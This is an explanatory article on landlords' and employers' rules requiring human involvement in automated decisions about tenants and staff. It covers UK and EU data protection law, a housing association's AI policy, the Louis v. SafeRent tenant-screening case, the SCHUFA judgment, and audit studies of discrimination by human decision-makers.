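# Requiring human oversight of AI decisions about tenants and staff

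## What the rule says and where it applies

Some landlords and employers do not let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make certain decisions about people without human involvement. The rule usually covers decisions that can deprive someone of a home or a livelihood, such as refusing a tenancy, taking a step towards eviction, rejecting a job applicant or dismissing an employee. Organisations write it into AI policies or into privacy notices for tenants and staff, and data protection, employment and housing laws impose versions of it in the UK, the European Union and parts of the United States. The wording varies, and it determines whether a person looks at every case or only at those where somebody complains.

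Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat. The letting agent uses a tenant screening service, which checks applicants' credit, income, eviction and criminal records and combines them into a score. Hers is a few points below the landlord's threshold, and the agent's software emails her a refusal the same evening. The score may well be unfair to her. *Tenant Application Screening*, a page by Pollock published by the surveyors' professional body RICS, gives the example of applicants who have rented in poorer postcodes and might score lower although their finances are sound.

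Suppose a call-centre uses software to rate every call a worker handles. His ratings stay below target for a third month, and the personnel system issues a notice of dismissal before anyone has asked whether he was taking the most difficult calls.

Under a rule requiring human involvement, neither the refusal letter nor the dismissal letter could take effect on the software's output alone. Someone at the letting agency would first have to take part in the refusal, and someone in the worker's management would have to take part in the dismissal. Organisations' rules differ on how much taking part requires of them.

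### The terms

Both cases involve personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. The organisation that determines why and how to use the data is the controller and is legally responsible for that use. Here the controllers are the landlord (or its agent) and the employer, even if they bought the software from someone else. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, tells organisations in *Policies and procedures* that they remain the controller for decisions made by a system they have bought in. Similarly, the housing minister held private landlords responsible for any decision they make, with or without AI tools, in a written answer to Parliament (Pennycook, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

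The applicant's score and the worker's ratings are both examples of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The legal definition mentions performance at work, economic situation and reliability. Profiling becomes part of automated decision-making (ADM) only when an organisation uses it to make a significant decision about someone with no meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly serious one, such as losing a home or job. Human involvement is meaningful, roughly, if a person considers the case before the decision takes effect and has the competence and authority to change the outcome.

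The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) advises organisations to consider the decision, its significance and the human involvement together. An employer that misidentifies the decision will look for its human reviewer at the wrong point in the process. The guidance is a draft, on which the ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. The ICO also says that automated decision-making (ADM) need not involve AI. A spreadsheet that rejects every applicant below a fixed income can qualify, so a rule that mentions only "AI" may not cover the oldest and simplest kind of automation. Many uses of AI also fall outside ADM. Software that summarises a meeting, for example, will seldom have a significant effect on anyone.

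### One landlord's policy

Thirteen Group, a housing association in the north-east of England, issued an *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Management Policy* in July 2026 that provides an example of such a rule. Of its five principles, "Human Led" bears most directly on individual cases. Under this principle, AI supports decisions but does not replace human judgement, and where decisions affect people "a human is always available to review or override an AI supported outcome".

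Thirteen has set up formal procedures to support its principles. A colleague who wants a new tool files a request, and the transformation team checks whether it is feasible. An AI Ethics Steering Group, which is supposed to provide independent scrutiny and represent customers, comments on the proposal before it goes to two internal boards for final approval. Any tool that handles personal data also needs an impact assessment, a written examination of the tool's risks to people. The IT department keeps a register of approved tools that lists each one's supplier, function, approval date, use and compliance record.

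These controls govern which tools Thirteen allows. They do not assign a person to review individual tenants' cases, and the register does not record who may overrule a tool's output.

The policy lists several uses already in place, including a bot that verifies claims for Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, part of which goes towards rent. Thirteen built the bot when the government began requiring landlords to confirm every rent increase online. According to Thirteen Group's *Trailblazing bot nets national award*, the landlord had more than 13,000 tenants on the benefit and one month to confirm their increases, which would have occupied 48 staff.

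The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, now lets other social landlords use such bots, but its *Landlord Portal* guidance allows a bot only to confirm tenants' housing costs. The bot may not, for instance, request an alternative payment arrangement, which can send a tenant's housing money straight to the landlord. The landlord must restrict the bot's account to a single role and remains responsible for the accuracy of the data. The DWP does not ask for a human reviewer for either the permitted task or the banned ones.

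Thirteen's arrears tool is a harder case. The policy approves machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data) from the supplier Voicescape to help manage debt and keep tenancies going. According to an account of this work in the trade publication Housing Technology, the product, Caseload Manager, determines whether a case needs "no action, automated engagement or manual intervention". The software thus determines which tenants in arrears will hear from an officer and which will get an automated message. That is compatible with the Human Led principle, because an officer is available throughout. But a tenant who gets automated messages may not deal with an officer unless she asks or her arrears get worse.

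Thirteen is stricter about text. Staff must review and understand any output from generative AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, before they use it. Read literally, the policy requires a person to check a letter that Copilot drafts but not an arrears prediction.

### Three strengths of rule

Organisations' rules on human involvement come in three strengths. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to the tenant or employee if no member of staff acts.

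Where a person must decide every case, software may supply notes or figures, but no decision goes out until a person has made it. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Use of AI Technologies* takes this position, telling residents that trained officers, not AI tools, make all decisions about eligibility, assessments and access to services.

When a person must approve the software's recommendation, it has no effect until they do. Stockport Council's *AI and automated tools* describes a similar arrangement, in which an authorised officer checks the information and makes the final decision whenever an automated process helps with one. In the rental example, the agent would see "decline" on the screen and have to confirm it. A conscientious agent would open the file first, but one who clicks through fifty recommendations in ten minutes might still claim to have followed the rule, despite having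 had little meaningful involvement in the decisions.

Where a person is merely available to review or override, the refusal goes out and can be reversed later only if the applicant objects or a colleague notices. Thirteen's Human Led wording guarantees only this weakest arrangement. Thirteen's staff may do much more in practice, and the policy's introduction promises that people "remain in control of key decisions", but it does not define a key decision or require that control to come before the outcome takes effect.

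In the engineering terms common in this area, a human is "in the loop" if a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Requiring only that a person be available is looser than either, because nobody has to monitor the system.

Many published rules mix the three strengths of oversight. Newham Council, in east London, tells residents that AI makes no final decisions about them, and that any decision affecting their rights or access to services is "made or reviewed" by a trained officer. A review can come after the decision has taken effect, so this wording allows the weaker arrangement. Mansfield District Council's *Knowing our tenants* promises never to make automated decisions about tenants "without staff oversight", which could mean any of the three strengths. Tunbridge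 Wells Borough Council's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* is also vague, requiring that AI not "solely determine" who gets services and that humans be involved. It is much firmer on enforcement, since an employee who bypasses human oversight may face a charge of gross misconduct.

Derby Homes' *Artificial Intelligence*, a social landlord's privacy notice, discloses more about automation than any of these. It tells tenants that the landlord's AI will carry out small-scale automated decision-making. Most decisions have a human in the loop, but automated triage selects which cases to escalate to staff. A tenant who is unhappy with an automated decision can ask for a person to look at it again.

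### What landlords and employers automate

Most of what social landlords automate today is far less serious than an eviction. *Aspirations and Applications of AI in Social Housing* (Williams, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) drew on 220 survey responses and 50 interviews, mainly from staff of nine English housing providers. It found that providers mostly use language models such as ChatGPT, but hope mainly to use predictive models for core services. Some landlords also automate contact with tenants. Saxon Weald replaced 18 inboxes with a system that reads messages and routes them to the right team (Hearn, *Which housing associations are leading the way on AI?*). Platform Housing Group makes automated calls to older and more vulnerable tenants who have been out of touch, and an officer visits anyone who doesn't respond (Merrick, *AI in housing*).

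Predictive tools bear more directly on whether tenants keep their homes. Together Housing, which owns more than 38,000 homes, uses a model to identify tenants in danger of losing their home through rent arrears. The landlord told Merrick that the model is 84% successful and has helped save more than £3m since 2023/24. That percentage does not show how many tenants the model flags by mistake. Together can tolerate some mistakes because its staff respond to a flag by offering support, but a landlord that responded with a possession claim could not. Arrears tools are widely used. LocalGov (2024) reported that 22 social landlords, with 830,000 tenancies between them, had by July 2024 taken up the Voicescape product that Thirteen helped to develop.

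Employers use comparable software on their own staff. Thirteen's approved list, for example, includes XDroid, which analyses language and data to assist the customer contact team with performance and quality management. A rating from such a tool is far from a dismissal, but a manager might base one on it.

Some employers appear to have handed recruitment decisions over to automated systems. The ICO spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement (quoted in Keystone Law, 2026). Keystone Law thinks these employers do not realise they are doing this. The sample is too small to generalise from, but the finding is a reason not to rely on an employer's word alone that a person makes the decision.

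### How common automated decisions are

Official figures show that few UK businesses use ADM. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data used ADM in 2024, rising to 10% of large firms. The government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Among businesses that used AI, 5% reported using ADM, rising to 8% of large ones. Since 41% of businesses with digitised data used AI, that 5% is about 2% of all businesses with digitised data. This does not prove that ADM use doubled, because interviewers asked only AI users about ADM this time and the wording of the question had changed.

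All these figures rest on what businesses report about themselves. The ICO cautions that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", because ADM by definition lacks meaningful human involvement. It infers that true ADM is rare, since people keep a role in many automated systems. But the recruitment findings suggest that some firms count a person as involved who contributes very little. The figures also depend on how ADM is defined. According to Bank of England figures cited by the ICO, 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved ADM but only 2% were fully autonomous, so the 55% must include many systems in which people still have some part.

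Fewer organisations have a written AI policy than use AI. In the 2026 survey, only 5% of businesses using AI had a formal policy on it, although 56% of the large ones did. Hearn reports that almost half of housing associations use AI and 60% have no AI policy.

The EU still prohibits automated decision-making, with a few exceptions. The UK now allows it in most circumstances if the organisation provides safeguards, such as human intervention on request. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the UK change to 5 February 2026.

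The change in the law has altered what some policies add to it, even though their wording is the same. Housing 21's *Data Profiling and Automated Decision Making* limits automated decision-making to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, based on the person's explicit consent or necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. UK law used to contain a similar list of exceptions, so a landlord that adopted this wording was promising little more than to obey the law. The landlord is now committed to more than UK law requires for most decisions.

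## Why landlords and employers keep people in these decisions

An organisation whose policy on automated decisions is stricter than the law uses more staff time and gives slower answers. It can defend the policy with five arguments. Software may lack facts that matter to a particular case. It may discriminate, and it can repeat a single error across thousands of people. A person who could lose a home or a livelihood deserves a hearing from someone able to respond. Someone has to be accountable for the decision. Tenants and staff also need grounds to trust the organisation, because they depend on it and cannot easily leave.

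Some of these arguments justify involving a person in every decision, while others justify only a right of appeal or better testing of the software. An American lawsuit over tenant screening helps distinguish the two kinds.

### Louis v. SafeRent

In the spring of 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a federal subsidy for low-income tenants, so a public agency would pay about 69% of her rent directly to the landlord. The management company, Metropolitan Management Group, turned her down because her score from a screening firm, SafeRent Solutions, was too low.

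In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the judge in the case, Kelley (2023), described how the score worked according to the plaintiffs. SafeRent calculates a number between 200 and 800 from an applicant's credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and eviction record. Each landlord chooses a minimum score, and SafeRent returns a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions. Landlords cannot change the formula, and they choose the minimum without knowing how much each factor counts, because SafeRent does not disclose the weights. The formula counted debts unrelated to renting but left out the voucher. With a voucher like Louis's, the housing agency would pay the landlord $1,380 of a $2,000 monthly rent, whatever her credit record, and she would pay the remaining $620.

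Louis appealed and sent references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, Associated Press). The company replied: "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." By then she had given notice on her old home. Her son found her another apartment through Facebook Marketplace, but it cost $200 more a month and was in an area with more crime.

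Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, applied to a different company that used SafeRent. It rejected her, citing her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record. She appealed with the help of a local housing advocacy group, and the company accepted her.

The two women and a community agency sued SafeRent in May 2022 on behalf of other applicants, and Louis also sued Metropolitan. Their main claim was disparate impact, meaning that a practice applied to everyone harms a protected group much more than others without a good enough reason. Plaintiffs don't have to prove that the harm was intended. They pointed to median credit scores in October 2021 of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers. A tenant score that relied heavily on credit history would therefore tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants, and leaving out the voucher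 removed the strongest point in a voucher holder's favour.

SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. In July 2023, Kelley let the discrimination claims against both companies proceed. Kelley read federal housing law as covering anyone whose conduct makes housing unavailable, and found that the complaint plausibly alleged that SafeRent controlled the outcome.

The plaintiffs and SafeRent settled before trial. The settlement was for $2.275 million and received final approval on 20 November 2024, according to the plaintiffs' law firm (Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*). Nearly $1.1 million went to the lawyers, according to Law360's *Louis et al v. SAFERENT SOLUTIONS, LLC et al*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) defines one of the two groups of beneficiaries as Black and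 Hispanic voucher holders who had been refused housing in Massachusetts since May 2020 because of their SafeRent score.

WRE News' *$2.3 Million Settlement in AI Screening Discrimination Lawsuit* reports that the settlement bars SafeRent for five years from showing landlords a score for applicants who use vouchers or recommending whether to accept them. Bedayn adds that an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score SafeRent plans to use. SafeRent admitted no fault and maintained that its scores were lawful.

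This was a private class action settlement, although some web pages describe it as a settlement with the US Justice Department. The department's part was to file a statement of interest in January 2023, giving the government's view of the law (U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*). The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether the score discriminated.

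### Facts the software does not have

A score reflects only the information its designers chose to collect. If the right decision depends on something else that a person could discover and act on, leaving that person out will cause avoidable mistakes. A jobseeker quoted in Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), commissioned by the ICO, imagined a strong candidate who ticks five boxes out of six. The jobseeker thought a recruiter might recognise the candidate's strength, whereas a machine would register only the missing tick. The call-centre worker whose ratings fall because he takes the hardest calls has the same problem.

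A software developer would reply that missing facts are a reason to improve the system. SafeRent could have added a field for housing vouchers, and the program would then have counted them every time, while a tired letting agent might forget. Developers can turn much of this context into data, and each time they do, it weakens the argument for a human reviewer a little.

The argument still holds for facts that nobody thought to ask about. A form could include a box for landlords' references, but the next applicant may need to explain a debt that a former partner ran up, or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. Applicants also often cannot tell which facts would help until they learn why they were rejected.

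Louis's case contains both kinds of omission. SafeRent's design left out her voucher, which the company could have fixed without employing reviewers. Her 16 years of on-time payments were revealed in a letter after the refusal, and taking them into account required someone who could read the letter and had the authority to override the score.

### Discrimination and repeated errors

People harmed by a biased letting agent can try another agent, but that does not help if both agents use the same score. The community agency that joined Louis's lawsuit described this happening to its clients. Leasing agents often told its staff that only applicants with good credit would pass. The largest companies, which had the most homes, were the most likely to use SafeRent or something similar. The agency could no longer regularly encourage its clients to apply to those companies.

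Recruitment tools carry comparable risks. The ICO's auditors found some that inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, and others with filters that let recruiters exclude people by protected characteristics. The filters made it easier for a person to discriminate, so adding a person to the process would have done little to solve that problem.

A more basic weakness in the argument is that someone who reviews one file at a time cannot see a disparate impact. An agent who opened Louis's application would have found a low score and some debts, but nothing to indicate that Black applicants score lower on average. Somebody has to compare results across groups to discover that, and software makes the comparison easier because an auditor can rerun the same formula on thousands of past applications. If the auditor finds a fault, one change to the formula corrects it for everybody,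 which is not possible with the habits of five hundred letting agents.

This objection is largely right. The settlement relied on withdrawing scores and validating new ones, and none of its reported terms requires a person to review refusals. There is still a narrower case for human involvement. If staff are allowed to override a score, a fault in it need not decide every case it affects. A run of overrides in favour of voucher holders could also alert landlords to the fault before they are sued. Both benefits depend on reviewers noticing errors, and researchers have tested in experiments whether they do.

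### A hearing before the loss

Even an accurate system can treat someone unfairly. On this view, a person who may lose her home or job is entitled to explain her side beforehand to somebody who can change the outcome. An organisation that never listens to her has wronged her, even if its decision is correct.

Louis's complaint was partly of this kind. "You don't get the individual empathy from them," she told Bedayn. Metropolitan did answer her appeal, but said it had no power to change the result. Douglas's landlord also received a negative result from SafeRent, yet it accepted her on appeal. This casts doubt on Metropolitan's claim and suggests that its refusal to hear appeals was its own policy, not a requirement of the software. The two applications differed in other ways, and Douglas had expert help, so the comparison shows little about how often appeals succeed.

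However, Douglas's appeal succeeded after she had been rejected, so a person may not always need to review a case before the decision. That depends on whether the organisation can undo the harm. A landlord who has let the flat to someone else cannot offer it to a successful appellant, and Louis was already due to leave her old home. A dismissed employee may miss a month's rent before winning an appeal. A later hearing is adequate only if the organisation delays the decision, or keeps the flat or job open, until then.

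The argument for a hearing is stronger for evictions and dismissals than for applications, because a sitting tenant or an employee has much more to lose and has usually arranged their life around the home or job. A landlord with forty applicants for one flat must reject thirty-nine of them, none of whom had a right to it, and could not reasonably interview each at length. However, an applicant whom the landlord rejected because of a mistaken record still has reason to want it corrected.

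Language models can now revise a recommendation in response to an explanation, so if responding to reasons were all that mattered, a well-designed chatbot could conduct the hearing. People who find that unacceptable usually want a listener who also has to justify the decision afterwards and can suffer for a bad one.

### Someone to answer for the decision

By their own accounts, neither Metropolitan nor SafeRent decided to refuse Louis a tenancy. Metropolitan wrote to her that a "third-party service" had denied it, and SafeRent told the court that it left such decisions to landlords.

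The argument from accountability is that whoever takes away a home or a livelihood should be able to give reasons, and should bear the consequences if those reasons are bad. Software can produce an explanation, but it cannot pay damages, lose a job or feel ashamed, so an identifiable person should be responsible for the decision.

Courts can hold an organisation liable for what its systems do without finding that a human made the decision. Kelley allowed claims to proceed against both the landlord and the screening firm. A rule that names a reviewer may even make matters worse by putting the blame on a junior employee who had no way to check the score he confirmed, while nobody questions the managers who bought the software and chose the threshold.

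Liability is slow and uncertain, though. Louis waited about three and a half years for a settlement. In an earlier Connecticut case against the same firm, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the plaintiffs failed to prove at trial that the firm had made housing unavailable. Kelley noted that the case concerned a different part of the firm's screening services, but it still shows how hard it can be to prove that a vendor is responsible. A court award also comes too late to help an applicant who needs to know this week why she was refused housing.

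Louis's case supports this argument and the argument for a hearing more than the other three. She needed somebody who could explain the refusal and reverse it. An organisation that accepts this should give the responsibility to someone senior enough to override the score or change the threshold, who may not be the person who normally processes applications.

### Dependence and trust

Tenants and employees cannot leave as easily as a dissatisfied shopper can. A tenant must find another home, a deposit and possibly a new school, and most employees need another job before they can resign. The ICO says that people using public services also cannot easily switch provider and may have little choice but to accept automation. It adds that when an automated decision goes wrong, the individual often bears the delay, stress and unfairness, while the organisation is little affected. Social tenants are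 in much the same position. Since they cannot protect themselves by leaving, the argument goes, their landlord should accept the limits tenants would choose, and most tenants would choose to have a person involved.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than a widely available figure suggests. The ICO's draft impact assessment states that 91% of UK adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input. The number comes from *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it covers only the 200 people whom interviewers telephoned in July and August 2024. These people had very little digital experience; for example, they avoided email or found smartphones difficult. About half were 75 or older.

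Among them, 91% regarded important decisions made without human input as a risk. Their concern was not specific to automated decisions, since 93% said the same about companies selling data for profit and 92% about hacked or stolen data. In the main online sample of 4,947 adults, no risk was chosen by more than 57%. DSIT advises caution in comparing the two samples because people may answer differently when they hear a question than when they read it.

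NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports a 2024/25 survey in which 65% of adults said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human. 61% said the same about getting information on how the decisions are made. Concern about using AI to assess welfare eligibility, the closest item to housing, had risen from 44% to 59% in two years. An appeal comes after the decision, so these answers support a right to human review more clearly than they support having a person involved in every case.

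Revealing Reality held online focus groups for the ICO with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. All of them disliked the idea of fully automated recruitment, but most accepted software that checked basic requirements, such as whether a candidate had sent the right documents on time. Many did not think of this as automation. They preferred tools that narrowed the field for a human to choose from over tools that scored games and tests. They gave few reasons for thinking humans decide better beyond common sense and reading between the lines. The researchers deliberately recruited many people from marginalised groups and reserved one of the four focus groups for people with negative views of automation, so the findings are useful for understanding people's reasons, but not for estimating how common their views are.

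Public preference is also not evidence that human involvement protects anyone. A signature from an officer who has not read the file might reassure a tenant without helping her. For trust to be worth having, the organisation must give people a way to check that it is deserved. It could start by telling them when it uses software. Revealing Reality's participants wanted to know this, and none could recall an employer mentioning it.

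Louis's case adds little here. She was an applicant, so she never depended on Metropolitan as an existing tenant would, although she had little time to look elsewhere. Her comment that "the system is always going to beat us" expresses a loss of trust, but it is only one person's view.

### The case for relying less on people

Human landlords and managers discriminate too, and researchers have measured this with audit studies. The researchers send out applications that are equivalent except for a characteristic such as the applicant's name, then compare the replies. Because they assign the names at random, a consistent difference in replies shows that the recipients treated the names differently.

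Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 American job adverts for new graduates in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men received 18 to 28% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men. A Black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a White man got from five.

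The gap for Black men was 5.1 percentage points in management but only 1.7 in office and administrative support. Braun and colleagues account for such differences with a simple model:

callback gap ≈ K × E

Here E is the share of the assessment that rests on subjective judgement, from zero to just below one, and K is a positive number that converts that share into lost callbacks. The model assumes that employers judge minority applicants less accurately than other applicants when they rely on impressions, but equally accurately when they rely on tests or certificates. If employers decide almost entirely on verifiable criteria, E is close to zero and the gap in callbacks nearly disappears.

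The researchers tested this by adding credentials to some CVs at random. In jobs that left little room for judgement, a sales internship narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. The original gap in those jobs was about two points, so either credential was enough to close it, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that left a lot of room for judgement, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. The researchers could not randomise the jobs, so something else about them may explain the difference. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that more human judgement means more fairness.

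Employers are also inconsistent with one another. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. The gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, so an applicant's treatment depended heavily on where she applied.

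Landlords show similar bias. J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets* describes an experiment with 25,428 inquiries about 8,476 rental listings. Each property manager heard from three fictitious renters over three days, in random order, with typically Black, Hispanic and White names. Managers replied less often to the renters with Black and Hispanic names. Zschirnt's *Tell me more* reports discrimination against applicants with Turkish and Kosovar names in paired applications to more than 5,700 landlords in Switzerland.

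Verhaeghe, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Rental Discrimination*, combined 475 estimates from 114 such studies in 31 countries. Discrimination was highest on grounds of ethnic origin, disability and social origin, which includes unemployment and the use of housing vouchers. For several grounds, the average effect shrank towards zero once they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to get published more easily. They found a consistent decline over time only for social origin. Estate agents discriminated less than private landlords on ethnic origin, which Verhaeghe and colleagues suggest may be partly due to standardised procedures and tighter regulation.

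Taking scores away from landlords may even backfire. Minneapolis limited their use of background checks, eviction history and credit scores, and researchers emailed landlords under different names before and after the change. *Do renter protection policies reduce rental housing discrimination?*, a press release reposted by C C (2025), reports that such policies may increase discrimination against some ethnic minorities. A landlord who can't see a credit score may rely on a stereotype instead. The SafeRent settlement carries the same risk, because it leaves landlords to judge voucher holders by other means.

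Some of Revealing Reality's participants had reached a similar view from experience. One described an interviewer's face dropping because of a candidate's age or sex, and thought software would at least be consistent. The ICO accepts in *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* that automation can help employers process large numbers of applications quickly and consistently.

This evidence undermines the idea that a person's judgement is fairer by default, but it does not show that software is fairer. Audit studies give their fictitious applicants equal qualifications. A score calculated without names would show no bias in such a test, but it could still reject Black applicants more often in practice because real applicants' credit histories differ. This was essentially the disparate impact claim against SafeRent. The studies also mostly test people who are free to follow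 their impressions, so they are strongest as evidence against giving reviewers that freedom. An organisation can instead require reviewers to apply written criteria and record a reason whenever they depart from them.

The other part of the rival case is expense. One of Revealing Reality's participants thought it "a waste of time" to check results from AI when a person "could have just looked in the first place". Studying each file properly uses up most of the time the software saved, but a reviewer who does not do so adds little protection. Another participant said a typical customer-service job attracts 100 or 200 applicants. At ten minutes each, reviewing 200 applications would take more than 33 hours.

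An employer with one vacancy rejects nearly everyone who applies, so reviewing only the rejections would save it hardly any time. Most organisations dismiss or evict far fewer people than they turn away, and a wrong dismissal or eviction does more damage than a wrong rejection. A landlord or employer with limited staff could reasonably reserve its most careful review for dismissals and evictions, and let software apply simple published requirements, such as a driving licence for a driving job, when first screening applicants.

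## Which outputs count as decisions, and which decisions are significant

When an employer uses software to reject every applicant for a driving job who has no licence, the rejection is automated, but the software may not have made a decision under UK data protection law. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of its draft guidance, covers what counts as a decision and when a decision is significant.

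### Evaluating a person or applying a rule

The UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, does not define "decision". The ICO interprets it broadly, as a conclusion that follows consideration or analysis and may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. For a system's output to count as a decision, the system has to evaluate personal information in some way. If a person has already set a simple rule and the system only applies it, the person made the decision. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept and uses a system to accept or reject cards accordingly.

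The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform for high-value properties. The platform's software analyses a person's letting history, ratings from previous landlords, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", then allows or blocks the lease. Nobody at the platform has decided in advance how to treat someone with excellent ratings and two late payments. The software weighs the two and rates the person as a higher or lower risk, so the ICO counts the result as a decision.

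A fixed income threshold is harder to classify. Suppose a landlord requires a yearly income of at least 30 times the monthly rent. An applicant for a flat at £1,000 a month then needs £30,000, and the software refuses a woman who enters £29,500. As with the payment cards, a person chose the rule and the software only compares two numbers. But the landlord is using her income as evidence of whether she will pay, and it may be misleading. She may have savings, or have paid a higher rent on the same salary for years.

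European regulators have treated equally simple rules as automated decisions. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which the Finnish data protection ombudsman ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi for automatically excluding credit applicants based on an age limit. The ombudsman noted that age alone does not show whether someone can or will pay. Income is better evidence, but the software applies the income cut-off in the same way. In 2021 the Italian authority rejected the food delivery company Foodinho's argument that its system fell outside the law because employees had set the parameters by hand. The ICO itself says that designing a system does not count as meaningful involvement in the decisions it later makes, which is hard to reconcile with the payment-card example.

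The draft guidance therefore does not settle how to treat an income threshold. If an online form only compares the applicant's own figure with £30,000, the landlord can argue that the landlord made the decision by choosing that number. The argument is much weaker if the software works out the income, for instance by reading bank statements and judging which payments are regular enough to count. A landlord writing its own rule would do well to cover both cases, because the applicant loses the same flat in each.

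### The SCHUFA judgment

Tenant screening usually involves two organisations, one that calculates a score and one that acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit bureau involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a Verfassungsblog commentary by the legal scholar Nathan Genicot, reports that SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96%. SCHUFA also outlined its method, which assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. It refused to reveal the factors behind her score or their weights,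 calling them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, much as SafeRent later argued in Massachusetts.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The answer depended on Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The CJEU separated this into three conditions and found that the score met them all:

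1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and says a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the concept was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, so the court regarded this as met.
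3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, although SCHUFA never dealt with her loan.

The court then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would have made no decision, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it. Applicants would lose their right to an explanation simply because two companies had divided the work between them.

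The court therefore ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates someone's ability to pay and a third party "draws strongly" on the result to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. It also settled an old dispute by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies, with a few exceptions, whether or not the person affected objects. It left the German court to determine whether an exception covered SCHUFA and did not order the company to disclose its formula. The judgment does not bind courts in the UK, which had left the EU by then.

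### Tenant scores and candidate rankings

A tenant screening score fits this reasoning closely. It predicts whether a person will meet payment commitments, and the landlord uses it to decide whether to enter a contract. If Mary Louis had applied for a flat in Germany, she could have cited the management company's statement that it could not override the screening result as clear evidence that it drew strongly on the score. SafeRent could have replied that each landlord chose its own minimum score. But lenders often set cut-offs for credit scores too, as Genicot observes, and the CJEU still regarded the credit score as the decision.

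A ranking can exclude candidates without anyone rejecting them. Suppose recruitment software ranks 200 applicants and the recruiter reads from the top until she has five people to interview. If she seldom gets past number 20, the applicant at number 150 has lost the job because of the ranking. If she reads all 200 applications and regularly interviews people from the middle of the list, the ranking is only one influence among several. An employer can check how much the ranking matters by counting how many interviews went to low-ranked candidates.

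By contrast, Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* classes the ranking of applicants as mere decision support, which the article does not prohibit. That is reasonable if a person then assesses every candidate, but not if nobody opens most of the applications.

An employer that builds its own ranking tool could also argue that SCHUFA does not apply to it, but this would help it little. The court reasoned partly that the lender could not explain a score that somebody else had calculated. Ruth Boardman and Nils Lölfing, two data protection lawyers, suggest that courts might distinguish cases where the same company calculates the score and uses it (Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*). Even then, the employer is responsible for both the ranking and the rejection, so one of its own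 acts must be the decision.

### Criticism and later cases

Scholars mainly criticize the judgment for making a score's legal status depend on what its buyer does with it. Genicot points out that one bank may reject everybody below a certain score while another treats the same score as one factor among many. The score would then count as a decision only for the first bank's customers. The credit bureau has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how buyers will use the score. Scores also reach landlords, employers and insurers. As one solution, Genicot considers treating every credit score as a decision. He notes that US law already requires credit bureaus to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the later use.

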